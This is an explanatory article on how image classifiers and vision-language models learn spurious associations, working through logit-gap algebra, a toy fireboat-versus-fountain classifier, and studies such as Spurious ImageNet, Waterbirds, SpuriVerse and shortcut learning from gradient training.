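# How a Concept Learned with One Class Causes Errors in Another: Spurious Associations in Vision Models

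## What a concept is in an image classifier and how it can tip a decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It learns from pictures that people have already labelled. The best-known collection, ImageNet, has 1,000 labels in its standard version, including "peafowl", "fire truck", "fireboat" and "fountain". A classifier trained on it usually labels an ordinary picture of a peafowl correctly. But when Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, generated pictures of a clearly visible peafowl with firemen beside it and no truck, the classifier labelled most of them "fire truck".

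Researchers call the firemen a concept, meaning a property of images that people can name, such as an object, a pattern or a kind of background. "Peafowl" is the true class (the class of the object in the picture), and "fire truck" is the induced class (the wrong answer the concept causes). Models that match pictures with free text have similar associations. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that returned smiling faces disproportionately often for the query "good".

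The last step of the computation is simple enough to do by hand, and it is the easiest place to see how a concept learned from images of firemen can cause an error on an image of a peafowl.

### From a picture to a label

A neural network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, then turns that list into another, and so on through many layers. The last list before the output is called the penultimate layer. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) examines a network whose penultimate layer holds 2,048 numbers. $\phi(x)$ denotes the list in this layer for a picture $x$.

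One step remains. For every class $k$ the network stores a list of weights $w_k$, one weight for each number in the penultimate layer, plus a single constant $b_k$, the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

The result is the logit of class $k$, a raw score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the model predicts the class with the highest logit.

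The last step is only a weighted sum, so anyone can split it into parts and see how much each part added. This is harder in earlier layers, where the effect of any one number depends on many others. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found that contributions to a logit were straightforward to compute at the final layer of the network they studied, but they had to use a linear approximation for earlier layers.

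### Concepts as directions

Concepts show up more often as combinations of numbers in the penultimate layer than as single numbers, which need not correspond to anything with a name. To find the concept "water jet", researchers usually run pictures with and without a water jet through the network and record the list of penultimate-layer numbers for each picture. They then train a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups of lists. The direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary is the concept direction for "water jet", called a concept activation vector when found this way. The further a picture's list reaches along this direction, the more water jet the picture contains, as measured by the network's numbers. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes this projection as a measure of the concept's presence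 and notes that linear separation is possible especially in layers near the top.

A concept direction can also be found without example pictures. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) write captions that mention the concept, feed them to the text half of CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions) and average the results. They then learn a linear map between CLIP's space and the classifier's. Their "concept strength" is the cosine of the angle between the picture's list of numbers and the concept direction, so it can be negative.

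Whether concepts are directions is an open question. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINOv2, proposes that a concept is how close a point is to a landmark in the space, rather than how far it lies along a line. If that is right, the algebra below would still be exact, because it holds for any set of directions, but it would be harder to justify calling a particular direction "water jet".

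### The gap between two logits

Suppose there are concept directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and that a picture contains the amounts $a_1(x), \dots, a_m(x)$ of them. Its penultimate list is then

$$\phi(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i + r(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is whatever the named concepts leave over. (If the directions have length one and stand at right angles to each other, each amount is just a projection. If they overlap, as "fireman" and "helmet" probably would, one has to solve for the amounts jointly, or the overlap counts twice.)

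Now put this into the logit formula. Each concept adds its amount times $\beta_{k,i} = w_k \cdot v_i$, which is the weight that class $k$ gives to concept $i$. The choice between the induced class $k$ and the true class $l$ depends only on the difference of their logits:

$$f_k(x) - f_l(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,(\beta_{k,i} - \beta_{l,i}) + (w_k - w_l)\cdot r(x) + (b_k - b_l)$$

A concept's contribution to the gap is therefore its weight for $k$ minus its weight for $l$, multiplied by the amount of the concept. When the total gap is positive, the wrong class $k$ scores higher than the true class $l$.

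A concept can therefore support the true class and still cause an error. Its weight $\beta_{l,i}$ can be well above zero, as long as $\beta_{k,i}$ is larger. A concept can also lower both logits and still push towards the wrong answer, if it lowers the true class's logit more. If a concept has the same weight for the true class and the induced class, it has no effect on the choice between them, however large that weight is.

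The sum over named concepts can look like a full explanation even when it leaves a remainder. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) treats all leftover directions as one more component, so that the contributions add up to the logit exactly, apart from the bias. An older method, interpretable basis decomposition, splits the class weights into concept vectors and leaves the picture's list of numbers whole. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) explains that this split also leaves a remainder. If the remainder accounts for most of the gap, the named concepts may have had little to do with the decision.

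### A toy classifier: fireboat or fountain

The following numbers are invented. A classifier has two classes, "fireboat" and "fountain", and three concepts: water jet, hull and stone basin. There are no biases and no remainder. The picture shows a fountain with a strong jet and a modest basin.

| | Water jet | Hull | Stone basin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight for "fireboat" | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
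| Weight for "fountain" | 0.8 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference (fireboat minus fountain) | 1.2 | 3.5 | −3.0 |
| Amount in the picture | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the gap | +3.6 | 0 | −3.0 |

The logit for "fireboat" is 3 × 2.0 − 1 × 1.0 = 5.0, and the logit for "fountain" is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 2.0 = 4.4. The classifier therefore predicts "fireboat" by a margin of 0.6, even though the picture contains no boat.

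The jet contributes 2.4 of the 4.4 points for "fountain", more than the basin does. But it also adds 6.0 points to "fireboat", raising that score from −1.0 to 5.0, so the classifier wrongly chooses "fireboat". Without the jet, "fountain" would score 2.0 and the answer would be correct. A ranking of the concepts that support "fountain" would put the jet first without showing that it causes the error.

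The answer changes when the jet passes 2.5, because 2.5 × 1.2 = 3.0, which equals the basin's contribution toward the right label. With the same weights, a fountain with a jet of 2.4 gets the right label, and so does one with a jet of 3 if its basin is more visible, above 1.2. These weights can cause an error, but whether they do depends on what else is in the picture.

Something similar happens in real networks. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) give each concept a signed score for its contribution to the gap between two logits. They extracted ten concepts from beagle pictures for a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and one of the ten favoured "English foxhound" over "beagle". Several others raised both logits by a lot, apparently because they capture what hounds have in common, so their effects on the gap partly cancelled. More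 of the same concepts clearly favoured "beagle" when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed that the network confuses with beagles less often. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved the gap more than removing random ones. They warn that their extraction method loses information, so the order and sign of the scores are more trustworthy than the sizes.

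*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a network in which every logit is by design a sum of concept contributions, with no remainder. It analyzes one of the network's errors, a basketball picture labelled "volleyball". Four concepts (balls, jerseys, people in shirts, and limbs) supported both classes. The paper also shows one concept that supported only "basketball" and one that supported only "volleyball". This is a single picture, but as in the toy example, most of the visible evidence supported both classes, and the outcome depended on the differences in their support.

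Carter and colleagues describe a case where a concept shared by two classes does no harm. In a middle layer of their network, the features that supported "fireboat" were roughly windows, a crane and water. The windows alone supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". Presumably, the windows in an ordinary fireboat picture push the network towards "streetcar", but the water outweighs them.

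### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

A concept like the firemen is usually called a spurious feature, though the word "spurious" causes some confusion. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that people in machine learning mostly use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, but it can still be reliable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon accounts for both, so changing the tide would not directly change the light, but the relationship is stable and can be useful.

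Neuhaus and colleagues, whose search of ImageNet turned up spurious features for 233 classes, offer three definitions that are more precise, each building on the one before:

- A concept is a *correlated feature* of a class if it often appears together with objects of the class but also appears without them. Bird feeders and hummingbirds are an example.
- It becomes a *spurious feature* when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class.
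- It is a *harmful spurious feature* if it is enough to trigger the label when the picture contains no object of the class.

One can establish that a concept and a class are correlated from the pictures alone. In the gap formula, the concept is spurious if it has a higher weight for that class than for the rival classes. It does harm only if its contribution is large enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. Many spurious features never contribute that much, and Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context to become more confident in a judgement.

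Păduraru and colleagues define a learned spurious correlation slightly differently, as a concept that has no causal relation to the class but whose presence significantly changes the classifier's probabilities. This definition covers concepts that raise the probability of a class and concepts that lower it, such as the stone basin, which lowers the score of "fireboat".

A concept is spurious only in relation to a particular class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the example of flowers, which are part of what makes a picture a "daisy" but are spurious for "monarch butterfly". A network can use one good flower detector properly for the first class and improperly for the second. A search for "bad" detectors would therefore miss the problem, which can be found by examining the link between the concept and the class.

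### Class extension and shared features

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a harmful spurious feature leads to wrong labels.

In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier also applies a class's label to objects outside that class. For example, it labels pictures of hummingbirds "hummingbird", but does the same for pictures of bird feeders with no bird. This may not lower test accuracy, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and may not include any feeders without birds. People then discover the problem only when they use the classifier on other pictures.

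A *spurious shared feature* is a concept that appears in pictures of two classes, but more often in one. For example, water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. The classifier associates jets with "fireboat" and mislabels many fountains that have one. These errors appear in an ordinary test because fountains with jets are a normal part of the "fountain" class.

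The toy classifier makes both kinds of error. For a picture with only a jet of 3, such as a burst water main, "fireboat" wins by 6.0 to 2.4. Any amount of jet would give the same result, because nothing else in the picture counts against "fireboat". In a picture of a fountain, the basin adds to the "fountain" score, so the jet must exceed 2.5 for "fireboat" to win. This suggests that a shared feature needs a stronger tie between concept and class, or more of the concept, to cause an error than a class extension does. The comparison is only rough, because with 1,000 classes instead of two, a lone jet would also have to beat all the other labels.

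The two patterns can occur together. Neuhaus and colleagues found pictures of bees on a hummingbird feeder that the classifiers labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This kind of feeder is a class extension because it appears only with hummingbirds in the training pictures. It is also partly a shared feature, because parts of it imitate flowers, which occur with bees too. The peafowl among firemen seems closer to the bee example than to the fountain example. Firemen don't regularly appear in peafowl pictures, so they are probably a class extension strong enough to override an object that the classifier otherwise recognises.

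### Errors from a concept that is missing

Firemen cause an error by being in the picture, but a concept can also cause an error by being absent. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the top tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow", and for another seaside picture the closest tag was "mammal". The usual explanation is that grass is a spurious feature of "cow", and that without it the score for "cow" falls too low.

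It is hard to be sure of that from the photographs, because the beach appeared just as the grass disappeared. The toy classifier has the same ambiguity. Suppose a fireboat is half hidden behind a stone quay, with values of 0 for jet, 0.5 for hull and 1 for basin. "Fountain" wins by 1.5 to 0.25. Either raising the jet value to 2 or removing the stone corrects the answer, so the error can correctly be blamed on the missing jet or on the stone.

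Beery and colleagues also tested the effect of unfamiliar surroundings on a larger scale, using camera traps (fixed cameras that photograph passing animals). Their classifier misclassified 19% of pictures from its training locations and 41% from new ones. A new location both removes the old background and adds a different one, so the higher error rate again includes both kinds of error.

Whether an absent concept contributes to a decision depends on the baseline. In the work of Visser and colleagues, the baseline is the complete absence of the concept, so an absent concept contributes nothing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the average training picture as the baseline. A concept that is less likely than average is marked "NOT" and makes its own contribution, and several of the largest contributions for the paper's bird classifier came from absent concepts. *Learning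 Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses an artificial picture about which the network is highly uncertain.

Suppose the average picture in the toy example has a hull value of 0.5. The fountain's lack of a hull, measured from that average, contributes −0.5 × 3.5 = −1.75 to the gap, which is evidence for "fountain". It contributes nothing when measured from a true zero. The gap is 0.6 either way. So contributions from two methods are comparable only if both measure from the same zero, and a method that measures from complete absence always gives a missing concept a contribution of zero.

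### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research on spurious features uses two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, as set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In its training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious feature here, as the background is in Waterbirds. Of the 162,770 training pictures, 1,387 show blond men.

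Average accuracy hides the problem because the rare combinations hardly affect it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious feature. On Waterbirds, a network with standard training reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

Păduraru and colleagues tried a harsher version with a more recent model. They removed the rare combinations from the training data altogether and trained only a final linear layer on top of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% on Waterbirds and 9.6% on CelebA. (The models differ, so the drop from the older figures is not purely an effect of the missing pictures.)

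Both test sets are much simpler than the peafowl case. Each has two classes, and every Waterbirds picture has either a land or a water background, so land is present exactly when water is absent. When a classifier mislabels a waterbird in a bamboo forest, worst-group accuracy counts the error but doesn't show whether the bamboo or the missing lake caused it.

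## The view that the training images teach the association

The simplest explanation of these errors is that the classifier has learned correctly from its training images, but those images are a skewed sample of the world. A jet of water counts towards "fireboat" because it was good evidence of a fireboat in the training images. If so, the errors come from the dataset rather than from a fault in the network.

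### The counts behind an error

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of fireboats and 1,000 of fountains, with a jet in 60% of the fireboat pictures and 20% of the fountain pictures. (These counts are invented.) For a picture with a jet, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{fireboat}\mid\text{jet})}{P(\text{fountain}\mid\text{jet})}=\frac{0.6}{0.2}\times\frac{1000}{1000}=3$$

Of the 800 training pictures that contain a jet, 600 are labelled "fireboat" and 200 "fountain". Labelling all of them "fireboat" is therefore right 75% of the time, and no rule that uses only the jet is more accurate.

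Under the softmax function, the gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the odds between their classes. So in a network whose probabilities match the counts, the jet adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the gap in favour of "fireboat". A missing jet subtracts about 0.7, because 40% of the fireboat pictures and 80% of the fountain pictures lack one. A network that ignored the jet would fit its training labels worse, unless it had other features that made the jet redundant.

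Other features often outweigh the jet. Suppose a stone basin appears in 60% of fountain pictures and 5% of fireboat pictures, independently of the jet within each class. The basin then favours "fountain" by 12 to 1, which outweighs the jet's 3 to 1 in favour of "fireboat", so the model correctly labels a fountain with both. It mislabels fountains with a jet and no visible basin. The training set has 80 of those and 570 fireboats with a jet and no basin, so labelling all 650 "fireboat" gives the fewest errors based on these two features, with 570 right and 80 wrong.

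The same rule causes more errors when the mix of pictures changes. Someone photographing a city might take ten pictures of fountains for every picture of a fireboat. If jets are as common within each class as before, a picture with a jet has a 77% chance of showing a fountain, but the network's weights still reflect the odds in the training images.

The counts are even more lopsided for a class extension. The training pictures show hummingbird feeders only with hummingbirds, so the probability of "hummingbird" given a feeder is 100% within that set.

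The counts are much less informative about the peafowl among firemen. Presumably no training picture shows both. Firemen appear almost only in pictures labelled "fire truck", and the bird's plumage almost only in those labelled "peafowl", so the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates to a combination missing from the sample. A skewed sample can explain why firemen count towards "fire truck", but not, by itself, why they outweigh a bird in plain view.

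The view makes predictions that could turn out false. Networks of different designs should learn the same associations from the same images, and changing the images should change the associations.

### Backgrounds and unfamiliar places

Some early evidence came from camera-trap images studied by Beery and colleagues. Each camera location had its own mix of species, so the background was a useful clue to which animal was in the picture. To see how much of the extra error at new locations came from the surroundings, they also trained and tested a classifier on images cropped to the animal. The error rate fell from 19% to 8% at familiar locations and from 41% to 20% at new ones. Cropping removed about half the errors in both places, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Some of the extra error must therefore come from what is inside the crop, either the appearance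 of the animal itself (which lighting and camera type might affect) or the bits of background still visible around it.

More training pictures from the same places hardly improved accuracy on cropped animals at new locations, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. One would expect this if the problem is the skew of the sample rather than its size, although other explanations would predict it too.

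*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) studied the question on ImageNet and included a test with backgrounds chosen to mislead the network. Neuhaus and colleagues cite it as evidence that networks are biased towards background context. But such tests start from a cue that the experimenter already suspects, so finding out how common these associations are requires a search that starts from the network.

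### A search through all 1,000 ImageNet classes

Neuhaus and colleagues begin their search by multiplying each of the 2,048 numbers in the penultimate layer by its weight for class $k$. The products form a list $\psi_k(x)$ whose entries sum to the class's logit, apart from the bias. The researchers compute this list for every training picture of the class and apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which the lists vary most.

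A feeder shows up in this analysis because only some hummingbird pictures have one. It is visible in about 15% of them, and those pictures differ from the rest in a consistent way. (A concept that looked the same in every picture of a class would produce no variation, so the method could miss it.)

The contribution of component $l$ to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)=s_l\,\big[v_l\cdot(\psi_k(x)-m_k)\big]$$

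where $m_k$ is the average list for the class and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The part in square brackets is how far the picture departs from the class average along the component. The factor $s_l$ is how much one step in that direction changes the logit. All the contributions together, plus a constant, give the logit exactly. The baseline here is the average training picture of the class, so a value of zero for the feeder component means as much feeder as in the average hummingbird picture.

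Each $\alpha$ concerns a single logit, but the label depends on the gaps between logits, so the next step tests the label directly. An algorithm starts from a plain grey image and changes the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make $\alpha$ as large as possible. If the resulting image shows mainly a feeder, and the network labels it "hummingbird" with high confidence, then the feeder alone can probably trigger the label. This works only with an adversarially robust network, meaning one whose training included small pixel changes designed to fool it, because the procedure yields meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

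For each class, the algorithm made such images for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten with the highest confidence. A machine-learning researcher then examined each of the ten alongside the five training pictures with the largest $\alpha$ and heat maps of the regions responsible. A component counted as spurious if the generated image showed mainly something other than the class object, the five training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and yielded 337 components. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 features in 233 classes.

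The number of spurious features found depends a good deal on the method. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) had reported 630 in 357 classes by examining single neurons under looser criteria, and still missed the hummingbird feeder. The count of 322 comes from one strict procedure applied to one network, so ImageNet may well contain more.

### Spurious ImageNet and its score

To test whether a component found inside one network leads to errors on real pictures, and whether other networks make the same errors, Neuhaus and colleagues used OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs. They ranked pictures by their $\alpha$ values and looked for ones that showed the feature without the class object. The robust network labelled graffiti without a train "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves without an animal "koala". Three ordinary networks of other designs gave these pictures the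 same wrong labels.

They used this material to build a test set, Spurious ImageNet. It covers 100 of the features, each for a different class, with 75 pictures per feature. A picture was included only if two people agreed that it showed the feature and not the class object, and at least two of the four networks gave it the wrong label.

The score for a class is an AUC ("area under the curve"). For hummingbirds, it is the chance that the network assigns a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a random ImageNet test picture of a hummingbird than to a random Spurious ImageNet picture of a feeder without a bird. A perfect network scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. The robust network scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually assigned a higher probability of "flagpole" to a picture of a flag without a pole than to a picture of a real flagpole.

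The table gives the average over all 100 classes for some of the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. ImageNet-1k is the standard version of the dataset, and ImageNet-21k is a much larger one with about 21,000 labels.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-1k | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet50 used in the search | 1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet50 | 1k | 57.9% | 0.651 |
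| ResNet101 | 1k | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet50 | 1k | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | 1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21k, then 1k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21k only | – | 0.943 |

A model can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC compares probabilities and does not measure which label the model predicts. The ConvNeXt-L with an average AUC of 0.910 scores 0.93 for "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting. It still labels more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill", though it gives them a slightly lower "quill" probability than it gives pictures of real quills.

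In a few classes the network seems never to have learned the object at all. The extreme case is "puck", where the network gave the label to all of the Spurious ImageNet pictures for that class. In the training pictures the puck is tiny or invisible, and ice hockey players fill the frame. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested whether networks rely on context mainly where the objects are small or off-centre, by painting the objects out of ImageNet pictures and measuring how often a network still gave the right label. Accuracy on the edited pictures was only weakly related to the size and position of the missing objects, so "puck" is probably not typical.

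### Do shared errors point to the shared images?

Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set, not the classifier, because the associations they found in one network also appeared in networks with quite different architectures. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet, and it would be a strange coincidence if each architecture had separately produced a link between graffiti and freight cars.

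Results from pre-training on ImageNet-21k also support this view. That collection has separate labels for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network can no longer treat them as evidence for something else without penalty. ConvNeXt-L's score rose from 0.803 to 0.910 with no change in architecture. However, ImageNet-21k also has far more pictures, which may explain the gain. Not every network improved, either. A small transformer called DeiT3-S scored 0.851 without the larger dataset and 0.845 with it. "Flagpole" also stayed difficult for networks trained on ImageNet-21k, even though the dataset has labels for both the flag and the pole.

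The bigger problem for the inference is that the networks also learn in much the same way. Nearly all of them adjust their weights in small steps to fit one label per picture. If that procedure favours easy cues, every network trained with it will learn them, and comparing such networks can't separate the effect of the images from that of the procedure. Separating the two requires keeping the images fixed and varying the training.

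The table contains something close to this comparison. Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet50 and the ordinary ResNet50 have the same architecture and training images, but they score 0.651 and 0.851. That difference is nearly twice ConvNeXt-L's gain from the extra data. Some of it probably comes from the robust network's poor accuracy, since a network that is often unsure about real hummingbirds will rank them lower. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) varies only the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on backgrounds and textures, as measured by which pixels influenced the output, and the effects extended to a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-1k. So the images seem to determine which associations a network can learn, but the strength of those associations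 depends a lot on how the network is trained.

The way the test set was selected also guarantees some agreement between networks. It contains only pictures that at least two of four networks had already misclassified, and the robust network's own $\alpha$ values determined the candidates.

In *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran four networks on the pictures for six classes and found that many pictures did not get the spurious label from all four. Depending on the network, the share that got it ranged from 45% to 68% for "fireboat" and from 33% to 93% for "hummingbird", but from 95% to 100% for "flagpole". Averaged over the six classes, the robust network used for the original ranking gave the spurious label to 84% of the pictures. The other three networks, which were not used in the selection,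 gave it to 58%, 65% and 69%.

The selection therefore inflates the error rate for the network that did the ranking, but most of the effect remains. With 1,000 labels available, a network that had not associated graffiti with freight cars would almost never label a picture of graffiti "freight car". In a small check, Neuhaus and colleagues also collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without using a network to choose them. The robust network gave 21 of the 30 the spurious label ("hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole").

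MaungMaung and colleagues raise a different difficulty for the counting argument, which is what to count. The network labelled a red flower "hummingbird", and changing the flower's colour changed the label. It also labelled a red feeder "hummingbird", but not a backpack restyled to look like the red flower. The cue seems to be some mixture of colour and shape that feeders and certain flowers share. If so, counting feeders in the training pictures would give the wrong frequency for the cue. This evidence comes from only a handful of pictures, though.

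More recent work uses Spurious ImageNet in ways that don't allow a direct comparison with the mean AUC. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve ways of using a ResNet-50 to flag the pictures as unfamiliar, meaning that they belong to none of the classes it was trained on. The area under the curve ranged from 58% for one method based on distances between features to 85% for the paper's own method, which is also based on distances. The underlying network was the same kind throughout, so its features do carry information that separates a feeder from a hummingbird, but the last step determines how much of that information affects the decision.

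### Models trained on pictures and text

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. One might expect them to avoid these errors if ImageNet's selection of pictures were the whole cause, but to still make them if the skew is in how people photograph the world.

These errors persist at a lower rate. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet by asking whether an object was present in pictures that did not contain it. GPT-4 suggested cues that often accompany each object, and an object detector ranked other ImageNet pictures by how clearly they showed each cue. The models wrongly answered "yes" for between 5% and 19% of the pictures with the strongest cue, and for between 0.2% and 1.9% of those without it. For the most recent model, Qwen3.5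 from February 2026, the rate was 1.9% without the cue and 18.8% with it. These figures are on the high side because, for every model and class, the method reports the cue with the largest effect out of up to 32 candidates.

Three open models wrongly answered "yes" for 9.5% to 12.5% of the Spurious ImageNet pictures with the cue. That is far below the rates for ordinary classifiers, but a classifier has to pick one of its 1,000 labels even if none fits, whereas these models could answer "no".

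Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), who also worked on Spurious ImageNet, ran a much larger search in *DASH*. They searched billions of web images for groups of similar images in which a model reports an object that isn't there, and found more than 19,000 such groups for 380 objects and three models. In one group, the model PaliGemma reported fireboats in images of water cannons. PaliGemma is not an ImageNet classifier, so the association between water jets and fireboats is evidently not limited to that dataset.

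Other groups are hard to explain by co-occurrence. PaliGemma wrongly detected a leopard in pictures of beads, and another model a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs and of bare feet. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the first error may arise because some spotted beads are called "leopard beads", although the beads in the pictures were of a different kind. The association would then come from words in captions rather than from objects appearing together in photographs. Nobody seems to have proposed a similar explanation for the frogs.

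The same study shows that the errors depend heavily on the model. On average, between 11% and 60% of the pictures found with one model also fooled another. Three versions of the model LLaVA-NeXT had the same image-processing part and training procedure but different language models. Of one set of pictures found with PaliGemma, 49% fooled the version with Vicuna, 31% the one with Mistral and 26% the one with Llama. The image data can't account for this difference. Part of it is a general tendency to answer "yes", since the version that was fooled most also answered "yes" most often when the object really was there.

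### SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with errors and worked back to their causes, whereas the studies above start with an object and look for cues. The researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly caused by a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one example, an umbrella leads the model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is visibly shining.

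To check the suspected cause, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it for each question, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 correlations, each with the original question and ten generated pictures.

Object co-occurrence, the kind of association in the fireboat example, makes up only a third of them. The largest category, at 37%, is what the study calls visual predominance. For example, when asked about a person sitting in a corner, the model answers about the figure jumping in the middle. The model may just be giving too much weight to whatever is most prominent, so a skewed sample is not the obvious explanation.

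All 15 models in the comparison scored below chance on the original questions. Guessing would give 40.7%, and the best two models scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's score of 15% means little, since the questions were chosen because it got them wrong. The other models' low scores are more informative, because they show that models from different companies tend to be misled by the same cues. On the generated pictures, which are simpler, the best score was 51%, by o4-mini. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are limited evidence about current systems.

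The fine-tuning experiment bears most directly on whether images teach the association. Yang and colleagues trained two open models further on some of the correlations and tested them on others.

| Further training | Llama-3.2-11B: unseen correlations | Llama-3.2-11B: ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
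| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on new pictures clearly changed how the models handled misleading cues, as the view predicts. But the models improved on correlations that were absent from those pictures. If a model kept a separate count for each association, correcting the count for umbrellas and rain would not help with ski poles and skiing, so the training must have changed something more general.

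Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend more to the whole scene, and that they normally depend on shortcuts for some of their accuracy. The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. In the generated pictures with a cue, the answer that the cue suggests is always wrong, so a model could score well by avoiding it. On ordinary questions the obvious answer is usually right, so a model with that habit would do worse, as both models did. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the lost accuracy but reduced the gain on misleading ones.

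## The view that the way networks are trained creates the association

The counts in the fireboat example don't account for the boat. A jet makes "fireboat" three times as likely as "fountain" only if the classifier has no information about the rest of the picture. If a hull is visible and hulls appear only on fireboats, the hull alone determines the label. An ideal predictor would then ignore the jet, but trained networks still use it.

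Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace the association to the training procedure. They consider tasks with a "perfect stable feature", one that determines the label by itself, such as the bird in Waterbirds or the hair colour in CelebA. The best possible predictor for the training pictures in these tasks ignores the background or the person's gender, so it would keep working when those change. Ordinary training could produce that predictor, so the question is why it produces a different one.

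### A cue the classifier does not need

Puli and colleagues reduce the puzzle to a linear classifier and artificial data. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A cue $z$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The classifier receives the list

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

The first entry is the cue, multiplied by a scale factor $B$. The second is the label, which represents the object. The other $d-2$ entries, $\delta$, are random noise. A classifier that used only the second entry would always be right.

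They trained on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$, so training had not got stuck. They then tested it on new examples with the correlation reversed ($\rho = 0.1$). Accuracy was under 40%, worse than guessing, and did not rise above chance even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

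On new examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the cue matched the label, but only about 30% of the time when the cue was misleading. It had labelled every misleading example in the training set correctly by memorising the noise in each one, which didn't help it classify new ones.

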